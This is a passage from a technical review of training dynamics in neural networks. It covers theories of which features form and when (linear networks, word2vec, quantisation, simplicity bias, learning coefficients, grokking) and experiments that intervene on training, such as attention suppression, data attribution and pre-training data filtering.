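Five of the six studies use Pythia models, so their agreement about the first thousand steps partly reflects a shared training recipe. But Ge and colleagues found that emergent latents also began to grow around step 1,000 in two Pythia-160M models with different seeds and in a GPT-2 model. Fitting a crosscoder on educational web pages instead of a general text collection made little difference.

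In the GPT-2 model, however, the initialisation latents seemed to peak some time after step 0, because the vectors that encode word position were so large at first that they dominated the activations. Ge and colleagues also considered BLOOM and OLMo, but their public checkpoints start too late or are too far apart to test for the same transition.

Researchers found the progression from tokens to broader categories in Pythia, OLMo, BLOOM and the Japanese-English model, using several ways of matching latents. The evidence that models use these latents is narrower, coming mostly from subject-verb agreement, with some from repeated sequences and the choice between two names. The largest models studied have about 7 billion parameters, and none of these studies follows how a model learns an individual fact or a method of reasoning.

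Most of the researchers also fitted their dictionaries to one layer at a time. If the model moved a computation from layer 6 to layer 8 during training, a crosscoder for layer 6 might show a latent fading even though the model still had the feature. Stecher and colleagues covered four layers but matched latents through time only within each layer.

Latents for particular words appear before latents for grammatical categories, and this order also has more than one possible explanation. The category latents may develop from the word latents, or the two may form independently, with the word latents first because they are easier to learn from frequent examples. Except in the small models with different readout settings, the researchers observed training without changing it, and their observations fit both explanations.

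## Theories of which features form and when

Models learn word frequencies before longer sequences, and latents for single tokens appear before latents for grammatical categories. A good theory would predict this order from how training acts on something researchers can measure beforehand, such as the statistics of the text. Saying that simple features come first explains nothing if a feature counts as simple only because models learn it early.

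### The two-layer linear network

Such a derivation works for a two-layer network with no nonlinear functions, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) splits the correlations between inputs and desired outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s. One pattern might link all the birds in a dataset to wings and eggs.

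For a single pattern, the network reduces to two numbers: a weight w₁ into the hidden layer and a weight w₂ out of it. The network has learned the pattern to strength a = w₁w₂, and the error is ½(s − a)². Gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a) and dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a).

By the product rule, da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a). If the weights start equal and positive, they stay equal, so w₁² and w₂² are both equal to a, and

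da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow when a is near zero, because the gradient of each weight contains the other weight as a factor. It is slow again near s, where little error remains. Integrating from a starting strength a₀ gives

2st = ln[a / (s − a)] + ln[(s − a₀) / a₀].

At half strength, a = s/2 and the first logarithm is zero, so the network gets there at

t = ln[(s − a₀) / a₀] / (2s).

With a₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 4 takes ln(399)/8, or about 0.75 time units, and a pattern of strength 1 takes ln(99)/2, or about 2.30. The table shows a network learning both patterns.

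| Time | Strong pattern (s = 4) | Weak pattern (s = 1) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 8.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 6.66 |
| 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.04 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 3.53 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 3.99 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.02 |

The error hardly moves at first, then drops steeply, then falls slowly while the weak pattern grows, even though the training rule stays the same. If the patterns started at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, they would reach half strength later, at times 1.32 and 4.61. Each would still take as long to rise from 10% to 90%, so the plateaus would be longer and the gains would look more sudden.

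The order depends on both the second layer and the data. With only one layer, the equation would be da/dt = s − a, and both patterns would reach half strength at about t = 0.69, with no plateau.

The exact solution requires squared error, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and small starting weights. Saxe and his co-authors simulated networks learning 32 items arranged in a five-level tree, and the predicted curves matched reasonably well even for a nonlinear network, though they warn that the match probably depends on the problem. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* extends the account to convolutional and attention-based networks, where "simple" means needing few hidden units, kernels or heads. A saddle is a point where the slope of the loss is zero but some directions still lead downhill, such as w₁ = w₂ = 0 above. Training slows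 near one saddle, escapes as a new pattern grows, and then approaches the next.

Biderman and colleagues report a similar pattern in OpenFold, a large model that predicts protein structures. The model seemed to learn the spatial dimensions one after another, and its early predictions were close to the best lower-dimensional versions of its final ones. The researchers ask whether any existing theory could have predicted this.

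If the linear theory applies to language models, latents should form in order of strength, each after a plateau whose length can be calculated. No one has tested this directly. A latent in a middle layer has no fixed strength s to measure, because the layer's inputs and what later layers need from it change throughout training. Olsson and colleagues suggested that paths through a linear network might correspond to circuits in a transformer, but did not develop the idea.

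### How the optimiser can reverse the order

The prediction that strong patterns come first also assumes plain gradient descent. Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, rescales each update to a weight matrix so that the update is about the same size in every direction. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed a simplified version of Muon in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. In that version, every pattern grows at the same speed, so the weak ones finish first because they have less far to grow.

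In the example above, each weight would grow at a constant rate of 1, so a = (0.1 + t)² until the pattern is complete. The weak pattern would reach half strength at t = 0.61 and the strong one at t = 1.31, whereas under gradient descent the strong one gets there first.

Dragutinović and her co-authors also trained an image network on handwritten digits with an added bright pixel whose position revealed the answer. The network began to use the pixel early when trained with Muon, but relied on the digit alone for much longer when trained with gradient descent. When they made the pixel brighter, gradient descent lost this advantage, presumably because the pixel had become the stronger pattern.

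The loss function also affects when a network learns each pattern. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the linear theory to a simplified form of next-token prediction and finds that, with a suitably weighted squared error, the network learns all the patterns at once. Real language models use a logarithmic loss, and most have been trained with the optimiser Adam rather than plain gradient descent or Muon.

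If the theory carries over to language models, two models trained on the same text from the same starting weights, but with different optimisers, should acquire their latents in different orders. No published study seems to have made this comparison. The studies that track latents through training mostly used one model family and one training recipe, so they can't show how much of the order comes from the text.

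### Predicting directions from word counts

The linear theory can make predictions about language if its patterns come from real text. Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a vector and trains the vectors so that words that occur near each other have large dot products. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified its loss and reweighted the word pairs so that very common ones would not dominate. Training then tries to make the dot products match a table that researchers can compute from the text beforehand:

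M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)],

where P_ij is how often words i and j occur together, and P_i P_j is how often they would do so by chance. A pair that co-occurs exactly as often as chance predicts gets 0, a pair that does so three times as often gets 1, and a pair that never co-occurs gets −2.

The table splits into perpendicular directions, each with a strength λ. From a small starting value a₀, each direction grows along the same S-shaped curve as in the linear network, over a time of about

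(1/λ) ln(λ / a₀).

Karkada and colleagues tested this on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The predicted curves closely matched those of the simplified model, and ordinary word2vec behaved much the same, with some mixing between directions. The first direction was closest to people's names, the second to words about government and the third to words about geography. Late directions were hard to interpret. For example, the hundredth in the simplified model was close to "doctor", "bar", "disc" and "oregon". The simplified model's vectors solved 65.1% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec.

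This theory comes closest to explaining which features form and when, because it derives both the features and their order from the text. But its directions are not latents in the sense used for language models. They are perpendicular, so there can be no more of them than there are dimensions, and a concept such as the difference between "man" and "woman" is spread over several of them. As training adds directions, this difference first becomes clearer, but directions added later mostly add noise.

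*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) connects the two cases by noting that the standard toy model of superposition, without its nonlinearity, has a solution made of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. The word2vec theory therefore describes learning without superposition and does not explain how a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

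*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) later extended the theory to finer structure. It reports that analogies such as king − man + woman ≈ queen are already present in the strongest directions of a co-occurrence table, and that they survive even if every word pair in the relation is removed from the text.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) explains why language models place the months on a circle. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. The strongest directions in these co-occurrence statistics are therefore waves over the calendar, and the sine and cosine of a once-a-year wave trace out a circle. The predicted shapes matched large language models' internal representations of months and historical years, and roughly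 matched those of US states.

The months still formed a circle in the word vectors after the researchers deleted all the month–month entries from the table. Words such as "ski" occur more often with "December" than with "August", and differences like this are enough to recover the order of the months. This is good evidence that the circle comes from seasonal patterns across the whole vocabulary.

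These comparisons concern finished models, but together the two theories also predict the order in which features form. Slower waves are stronger, so they should form first. If the association between months decays by a factor of e over half a year, the once-a-year wave is about 3.7 times as strong as the twice-a-year one. A model should then learn the rough time of year before it separates neighbouring months. This would be easy to test with checkpoints, but nobody seems to have done so.

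A real model's readout also has one vector per word, so it is a natural place to test the theory. In Pythia, however, He and colleagues needed far more principal components than sparse latents to fit the readout's development equally well. The theory also leaves out context. The word "May" can be a month or a verb, and when the prompt makes clear that it is a month, a language model's representations of the months form an increasingly good circle in later layers.

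### Skills in order of frequency

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed a different theory, the quantisation model, which is based on frequency rather than strength. It treats a language model's ability as a collection of discrete skills. Barez and colleagues explain that each skill may appear abruptly while the total loss falls smoothly, because some skills are useful much more often than others.

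Suppose a model learns any skill after 10,000 useful examples. A skill that helps on one token in 1,000 would appear after 10 million tokens, and one that helps on one token in 100,000 after a billion. If the k-th most common skill is useful on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+α), the number of skills learned after D tokens grows as

n ∝ D^(1/(1+α)),

and the loss that the missing skills still cause shrinks as n^−α. With α = 0.5, ten times as much text gives about 4.6 times as many skills and removes about 54% of that remaining loss. A long series of sudden gains thus adds up to a smooth curve.

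Evidence from word learning gives the theory some support, since a token's frequency largely determines when a model learns it. But the theory treats skills as additive, as *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) notes, and many skills depend on others. For instance, a model learns facts about different people only after it forms the attention patterns that all of those facts depend on.

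Liu and colleagues take such connections into account. They found that tasks with similar function vectors also have similar learning curves, and used this to predict the curves of held-out combined tasks. The relation does not explain why a model learns either task when it does.

The quantisation model predicts that a latent grows abruptly, at a time inversely proportional to how often it helps with prediction. This differs from how often the latent is active, since it can be active on many tokens whose predictions it barely affects. The evidence on abruptness is mixed, because Ge and colleagues found both sudden and gradual latents, and a sparsity penalty can make gradual growth look sudden. The predicted times seem to be untested, and testing them would be difficult for rare latents, which a sparse autoencoder is most likely to miss.

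### Simple statistics before complex ones

Other researchers argue that networks learn simple statistics first, a tendency called distributional simplicity bias. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Refinetti and colleagues in which networks first learned how the averages of different classes differ, then how pairs of variables vary together, and only later relationships among three or more variables.

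Belrose and colleagues extended this to real data in 2024 and found U-shaped loss curves. For example, suppose artificial text has the same word-pair frequencies as English but is otherwise random. A model's loss on this text falls while the model learns word pairs, then rises once it starts to rely on grammar and longer phrases, because the text has none.

There is some evidence of a matching internal structure. Chang and Bergen, whom Biderman and colleagues also cite, found that language models form a small subnetwork for word-pair predictions early in training. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) is one of several other studies of the same bias.

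It is hard to tell whether models prefer simple patterns or merely frequent ones. Biderman and colleagues suggest that the apparent preference for simple patterns might be entirely a preference for unusually frequent ones, if nature or the way people collect data makes simple patterns common. In *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026), for example, models learned before step 100 which verbs take an object. They learned finer classes of verbs after step 100 and relative clauses after step 1,000. This order seems to follow complexity, but the paper acknowledges that differences in frequency could also produce it.

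A definition of simplicity that does not refer to frequency would help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the length of the shortest description. The cost of a solution is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to correct its errors on the data. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, while a complex rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.3. After n examples, the costs are

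100 + 0.5n and 1,100 + 0.3n.

The simple rule compresses the data better up to 5,000 examples, and the complex one does after that. Marty and colleagues found that, on a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks switched between features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

This suggests that during pre-training, a latent for a general rule should replace narrower latents once the model has seen enough text to make the rule worth learning. But the number of updates must matter too, since models trained with smaller batches reach the n-gram stages after less text.

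The direct evidence from latents is weak. Ge and colleagues found only a loose link between a latent's complexity and when it peaked, and they did not control for frequency, so their result does not favour simplicity over frequency as an explanation of when features form.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures a solution's simplicity by the shape of the loss around it. A solution is simpler in this sense if many small changes to its weights leave the loss almost unchanged, because the weights then need to be specified less precisely.

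The local learning coefficient makes this exact. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above that of the solution. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears,

V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ,

where C is a constant and λ is the coefficient. If the loss near a solution is w₁² + w₂², the allowed settings form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight is free to vary, the allowed settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ = ½. Halving ε cuts the disc's area by half but the strip's by only 29%.

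Nobody can compute this volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead let the weights wander randomly near the solution, with a pull towards low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average. With n training examples, the estimate is

λ̂ = (n / ln n) · (average loss while wandering − loss at the solution).

An average rise of 0.001 with a million examples would give about 72.

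The theory could also explain why learning proceeds in stages. After n examples, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately nL + λ ln n, where L is the solution's average loss. If one solution has L = 2.0 and λ = 10 and another has L = 1.9 and λ = 100, the learner prefers the simpler one up to about 8,100 examples and the more accurate one after that, much as in the compression example. Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, however, so experiments are needed to determine whether real training makes the same switch.

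According to Barez and colleagues, Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimated coefficient changed in small transformers at about the times when recognisable structures formed. Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient for one attention head at a time in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. Heads of the same type had similar curves. Heads with higher values tended to memorise more multigrams, which are common sets of tokens that can have other tokens between them, while heads with lower values tended to follow simple procedures such as induction or matching brackets.

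Wang and colleagues found a circuit for multigrams that nobody had described before, without having to specify in advance what kinds of head to look for. That is more impressive than detecting induction heads again. But the estimates take a lot of compute, and the method for single heads has so far worked only in toy models.

The evidence on timing is retrospective. Researchers trained a model, estimated the coefficient at saved checkpoints, and then matched its changes to events in the completed run. A run has many events and many changes in the coefficient, so some matches are likely to be coincidences. A stronger test would specify in advance which change in the coefficient signals a new structure, and then predict a structure before it appears. Barez and colleagues report that nobody has done this yet.

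The theory suggests that the coefficient should change in a real language model when a new group of latents forms. Researchers could use a crosscoder to measure independently when the latents form, but no published study seems to have compared those times with changes in the coefficient. Even if the times matched well, the coefficient would not show which latents to expect, because it is a single number for a whole network or component.

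### Grokking in modular addition

The most complete account of learning so far comes from a small network that learns addition in which the numbers wrap around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network trains repeatedly on some of the possible sums and soon gets them all right, but its accuracy on the remaining sums stays near chance. Much later in training, that accuracy rises sharply. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

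Nanda and colleagues took apart the finished network in 2023 and found that it treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, which add up to 420°, or 60° after a full turn. That is the position of 2. A network can do this with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and then give each possible answer c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. The real network combines several such waves, which separates the right answer more clearly from its neighbours.

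Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could measure how much of it each earlier checkpoint contained. For example, one can delete everything except the waves that the finished network uses and see how well the checkpoint still performs. Barez and colleagues call this kind of measurement a progress measure. By this measure, the general mechanism grew gradually while test accuracy was flat. Accuracy jumped once this mechanism dominated and the network removed the components it had used to memorise sums.

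A later theory explains why the switch happens. Training of this kind includes weight decay, which steadily pushes the weights to be smaller. Memorising needs larger weights with every extra sum, while the general mechanism needs weights of about the same size however many sums there are. With enough training examples, the general mechanism therefore needs smaller weights than memorising, so weight decay favours it.

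Varma and colleagues used this argument in 2023 to predict behaviour that nobody had reported. If a network that has already generalised is trained further on a much smaller set of sums, it should go back to memorising. If the size of the set is near the threshold, the network should generalise only partly. Both predictions were correct, which is stronger evidence than any of the matches found after training.

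Pre-training differs in ways that matter to this explanation. A language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so it has much less opportunity to perfect a memorised solution before it finds a general one. Its dataset is much larger, and its weight decay is usually weaker. Barez and colleagues conclude that no one has shown that the quantitative results on grokking transfer to large-scale pre-training.

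Evidence outside grokking also shows that a mechanism can form before behaviour changes. In Zucchet and colleagues' models, the attention patterns for recalling facts formed during a plateau. However, a sudden change in behaviour doesn't mean that any component changed suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads developed induction behaviour gradually, and their contributions added up to a sharp transition.

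If the grokking account holds for language models, latents belonging to a general mechanism should strengthen before performance improves, and latents for memorised cases should fade afterwards. Bayazit and colleagues' results on subject–verb agreement loosely fit the second prediction, because latents for particular words lost influence as latents for grammatical categories gained it. But accuracy was already high before much of that change, and nobody has shown that the early latents stored memorised cases. Testing the account properly would require a progress measure for agreement, which can't be built without understanding the finished mechanism as precisely as Nanda and colleagues understood the one for addition.

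## Tests of what causes a mechanism to form

The later theory of grokking is convincing mainly because Varma and colleagues changed the training set and the network behaved as they had predicted. Most studies of language models instead compare checkpoints from a completed run, in which many things change at once. In a few, researchers altered the architecture, the data or the network's internal activity during training, then checked which mechanisms formed.

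### Function and formation

Ablating an attention head tests what the head does at one checkpoint. Testing what caused it to form requires changing the training run. Papers describe both kinds of experiment as causal, so readers can easily mistake evidence about a head's function for evidence about its formation.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) explains how ablation can mislead. A structure may form early and lose its purpose, like the human tailbone, but become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does damage. Ablation at the end of training also can't show whether the network needed the structure while it was learning.

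Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences containing two labelled images and then a repeat of one of them, whose label the model had to give. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to look up the answer in the context. In the trained model, ablating the strongest of the eight heads in the second layer reduced accuracy by about 1%, and ablating any other single head made almost no difference. But the strongest head could reach 98% accuracy with the other seven ablated, and those seven could do about as well without it, so ablating one head at a time did not show how much each could do.

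They then trained the model again with only one second-layer head active from the start. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, so no particular head was necessary, but learning was slower than with all eight active.

The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge in the full network. But the second to emerge was the third slowest alone, perhaps because the first head helped it. The order in which components emerge in an ordinary run therefore does not reliably show how hard each is to learn.

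### An architecture that makes induction easier

An attention head determines where to attend by comparing the current token's query vector with the key vector at each available position. In a one-layer model, a key contains nothing about the preceding token, so at the second B in A B C A B, the head can't select C as the token that came after the first B.

Olsson and colleagues removed this obstacle with what they call a smeared key. Each head gets one extra trainable number, α, and its key at position j becomes

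s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁, with s = σ(α),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If s is near 1, the head is an ordinary one. If s is near 0, the key at C is almost entirely B's key, so a query for B leads straight to C.

With this change, one-layer models developed the improved use of context that they otherwise lack, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual. The one-layer result is evidence against one alternative explanation of the transition, that it happens when layers learn to build on each other's results, because a one-layer model has no other layer to build on.

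Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the improvement, but they warn against strong conclusions about large models, where other mechanisms may contribute or take over later. The experiment also shows that models acquire the ability sooner when they don't first need a separate head to copy information about the previous token. It doesn't show what in the text makes the ability useful.

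### Suppressing syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues intervened directly on a mechanism in BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads attend to words that are grammatically linked to the current one. For the word "nests", one head might attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds".

In ordinary training with three seeds, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Scores on BLiMP, the grammar test that uses sentence pairs, began to rise soon afterwards. But across seeds, models with more syntactic attention were no better at language tasks, so the attention might have been only a side effect.

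To find out, Chen and colleagues changed the training loss to

L = L_fill-in + λ · Σ γ(i, j),

where the sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were as follows. GLUE is a set of language tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

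| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Models with suppressed attention never showed the sudden gain in grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, but this seems too strong. Chance on BLiMP is 0.50, so the suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over chance. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of what it needs. The penalty must also discourage attention that is useful for purposes other than grammar. The loss and GLUE scores got worse too, so part of the fall in BLiMP may be due to general damage.

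Even so, this is much better evidence than the order of events in an ordinary training run, because it shows that preventing one structure from forming also holds back a later ability. The experiment doesn't show what made the syntactic attention form.

The effect of suppression also depended on when it ended. With the penalty on, the loss had a separate early drop at around step 6,000, which suggests that the model had found a different strategy. If the researchers removed the penalty well before this drop, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. If they removed it afterwards, the usual spike in syntactic attention did not occur, but the harm to the model was limited. Removing it during the drop produced the worst models on every measure.

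The slight benefit of suppressing syntactic attention until step 3,000 is less certain, because Chen and colleagues chose that setting for having the lowest test loss, and its advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The finding about timing matters more for explaining how models learn, because the same change to training can have different effects depending on what the model has already learned.

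### Bursty and long-tailed data

Text is bursty, meaning that words cluster. For example, a rare surname that appears once in an article will probably appear again soon. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such patterns cause models to learn from context.

They used images of handwritten characters so that they could control the statistics. Each training sequence had eight images with their labels, followed by an image for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by memorising the labels. In bursty sequences, the character to be labelled also appeared three times in the context, so the model could copy the label from there instead. A second character also appeared three times, which prevented the model from succeeding by choosing the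 most common label.

To test learning from context, the researchers used characters that the model had never encountered and assigned their labels at random, so that chance was 50%. To test memory, they used familiar characters that did not appear in the context. They then varied one property of the training data at a time:

- A higher share of bursty sequences improved learning from context and weakened memory for labels.
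- Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same two effects.
- Giving each character several possible labels, with only one used within any sequence, also improved learning from context.
- So did using more varied images of each character.

Several of these changes make memorising harder, which may explain why they make models more likely to use the context. Chan and colleagues make this argument about the varied images, which seemed to hinder memorisation more than they hindered learning from context.

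In these experiments, models could not keep both abilities at a high level, but they could when the frequency of the character with rank r was proportional to 1/r, so that the most common character appeared 100 times as often as the hundredth. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this distribution. Models trained on it memorised the common characters and used the context for new ones, but never memorised the rare ones.

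The architecture mattered too. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters and the same training data did not learn to use the context, and neither did transformers trained on data without the right statistics.

Chan and colleagues therefore have good evidence that these statistics determine whether the ability forms, at least in small transformers trained on images. But they measured only the ability, so their results don't show which heads the data produced.

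### Estimating which samples built a head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which pieces of real text contribute most to a particular head. They estimated how much the head's performance would change if one training sample counted slightly more, using a method called an influence function:

1. Choose a head and define a score f for what it does. For an induction head, they used sequences of repeated random tokens and measured how much the head directly raised the logit of the token it should copy.
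2. Compute ∇f, the slope of that score with respect to the head's own weights.
3. For each training sample z, compute ∇L(z), the slope of that sample's loss with respect to the same weights.
4. Estimate the curvature H, which describes how quickly the slope of the overall loss changes as those weights move. The exact matrix is too large to invert, so they used an approximation.
5. Combine these into the influence I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f, and rank the samples by it.

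The formula follows from giving sample z a small extra weight ε in the loss. This would shift the best parameters by about −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z), and the dot product of that shift with ∇f gives the change in the head's score.

Suppose the head has a single weight, the sample's loss has a slope of −0.4, the curvature is 2, and the score has a slope of 3. The influence is then 0.4 × 3 / 2 = 0.6, so giving the sample an extra weight of 0.01 in the training loss would raise the head's score by about 0.006. With a curvature of 20, the effect would be a tenth as large, because changing the head's weight would raise the loss on the rest of the data more steeply.

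The derivation assumes that the weights already minimise the loss, which is far from true early in pre-training. The estimate also includes only a sample's direct effect on the chosen head. Text that mainly strengthens the earlier head that an induction head relies on could score low despite being important. For both reasons, the ranking needs an independent test.

### Deleting and duplicating those samples

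Chen, Luo and Pan tested their ranking by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, using the original settings, seeds and data order. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 training samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999, when its strongest induction head forms, and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. In some runs they blocked the model from learning from these samples, and in others they inserted extra copies of them at step 900.

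Deleting the samples delayed or weakened the head, and adding copies made it form sooner. Deleting or adding the same number of random samples had little effect. Results were similar for heads that attend to the previous token.

The most influential samples included a lot of repetitive XML, LaTeX and code, as well as apparent junk such as "AczgAczgAczg". To test whether any text with repeated short sequences would work as well, Chen, Luo and Pan built a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for other properties such as the type of source. It had a smaller effect than the samples chosen by influence. Samples were also less effective when chosen by an influence estimate based only on where the head attends, and not on what it copies.

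The size of the effect depends on when one measures it. Models with deleted samples and models with added ones eventually reached similar induction scores. Within the period studied, the head continued to develop when the researchers blocked a random 95% of the samples. These results show that the influential samples change how quickly the head forms but do not determine whether it forms, although the paper describes them as necessary and sufficient for the head.

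The timing of samples within the run seemed to matter little. Influential samples were spread evenly through the period, and those from steps 1,000 to 1,100 or 1,900 to 2,000 still had their effect when the researchers moved them to steps 1,400 to 1,500. So no special batch of text set off the sudden rise. Chen, Luo and Pan suggest that the effect of ordinary text accumulates until the head forms. The two-layer linear network behaves similarly, since the same data and training rule produce first a plateau and then a rapid gain.

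They also used a language model to extract patterns from the top 2,000 samples and write programs that generated artificial text with those patterns. Adding this text raised the four models' induction scores by 10 to 16% at the end of the period studied. The 14-million-parameter model scored 0.432 without it and 0.485 with it. The scores were still rising during that period, so part of the difference reflects earlier learning. In the 160-million-parameter model, patterns found with the smallest model raised the score more than patterns found with the 160-million-parameter model itself, which raised it by only 2.6%.

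Something that causes one head to grow may not have the same effect on another. In the smallest model, most heads responded to an intervention in the same direction, and none changed by much more than 0.1. In the largest, some heads strengthened and others weakened, one of them by 0.26. The text seems to promote induction in general, while other factors influence which heads carry it out.

The models' use of context rose and fell with their induction scores, which Chen, Luo and Pan present as causal evidence that induction heads support the use of context. The evidence is weaker than they present it to be, because changing the text can affect every part of the network, and repetitive text could improve the use of context through several components at once. They accept that hidden common causes remain possible. Singh and colleagues avoided most of this problem by controlling the heads directly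 during training.

The method can also be applied to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. In a preliminary test on Pythia-70M, the most influential text for a latent that responds to mathematical notation was full of LaTeX. This result is unsurprising and gives little evidence about what caused the latent to form, because text that activates a latent can easily resemble the text that produced it. The retraining experiments covered only attention heads. The researchers estimated influence in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but didn't retrain them.

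### Removing a subject from pre-training

The largest of these experiments concerns knowledge rather than a known mechanism. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each to test whether filtering the training data could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon.

One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the strongly filtered model, the researchers removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. For the weakly filtered model, they used the same filter for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, they removed a document flagged by the blocklist only if a classifier also judged it to be on the unwanted subject.

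Both filtered models learned much less about the subject. When they scored each answer separately instead of choosing from a list, they performed close to chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

Models pre-trained on data filtered to remove documents about a subject predictably knew less about it. They also did not easily relearn it, even over 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. In contrast, a method that suppresses knowledge after pre-training quickly stopped working, even when the further training used unrelated Wikipedia text. This suggests that the filtered models never acquired most of the knowledge, while suppression only made it harder to reach.

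The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so removing the subject from the training data had not damaged their general ability to use context.

Removing about 8% of documents prevented a model from learning a narrow subject, but blocking 95% of samples for a time did not stop an induction head from developing. This is probably because relatively few documents cover the subject, while repetition occurs in almost all text. Filtering is a good way to find the cause of something that depends on identifiable documents, but it works poorly when a model can learn the same thing from nearly every document.

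O'Brien and colleagues released the models so that researchers could study how removing data affects internal mechanisms as well as behaviour. Their own tests measure behaviour, so they show where the knowledge came from but not how the model stores it.

### Forked runs

In a forked run, researchers take one checkpoint and continue training from it in two or more ways, changing a single factor between the continuations. The models share the same weights and training history up to the fork, so any systematic difference between them must come from what happened afterwards. When researchers instead train two models from scratch on different data, the models may differ because of anything that happened during training.

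Several existing experiments use this design or something close to it. The Pythia experiment with changed pronouns is one, and Chen, Luo and Pan continued some of their runs from official Pythia checkpoints. The two filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are effectively a fork, because their data differ only in the last 50 billion tokens. The experiments in which Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on syntactic attention at different steps are also effectively forks.

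Forking a training run cannot reveal causes that acted before the fork. Pythia-14M had already trained on plenty of repetitive text by step 1,000, so deleting repetitive samples after that point tests whether the head needs more of them to form, but not whether it could have formed without any.

Keeping the seed and data order the same makes small effects easier to detect, but the result may apply only to that run. Any change to the data will make two continuations diverge somewhat, so researchers also need a control continuation with a change that shouldn't matter. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* used random deletions for this.

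### The run or the data set

Which document is responsible for a behaviour also depends on what one holds fixed. Biderman and colleagues distinguish between a document's average effect across retrainings on reshuffled data and its effect in the actual training run. They complain that researchers often confuse the two.

The answers can differ because data from late in training generally has more influence on the finished model. Suppose that removing a certain document lowers a test score by 0.01 if the model reads it early and by 0.05 if it reads it late. If the model read it early, its effect in that run was 0.01, which is the figure needed to explain why this model behaves as it does. Over many reshuffled runs, with early and late equally likely, its average effect would be 0.03, which is the figure needed to choose data for the next model.

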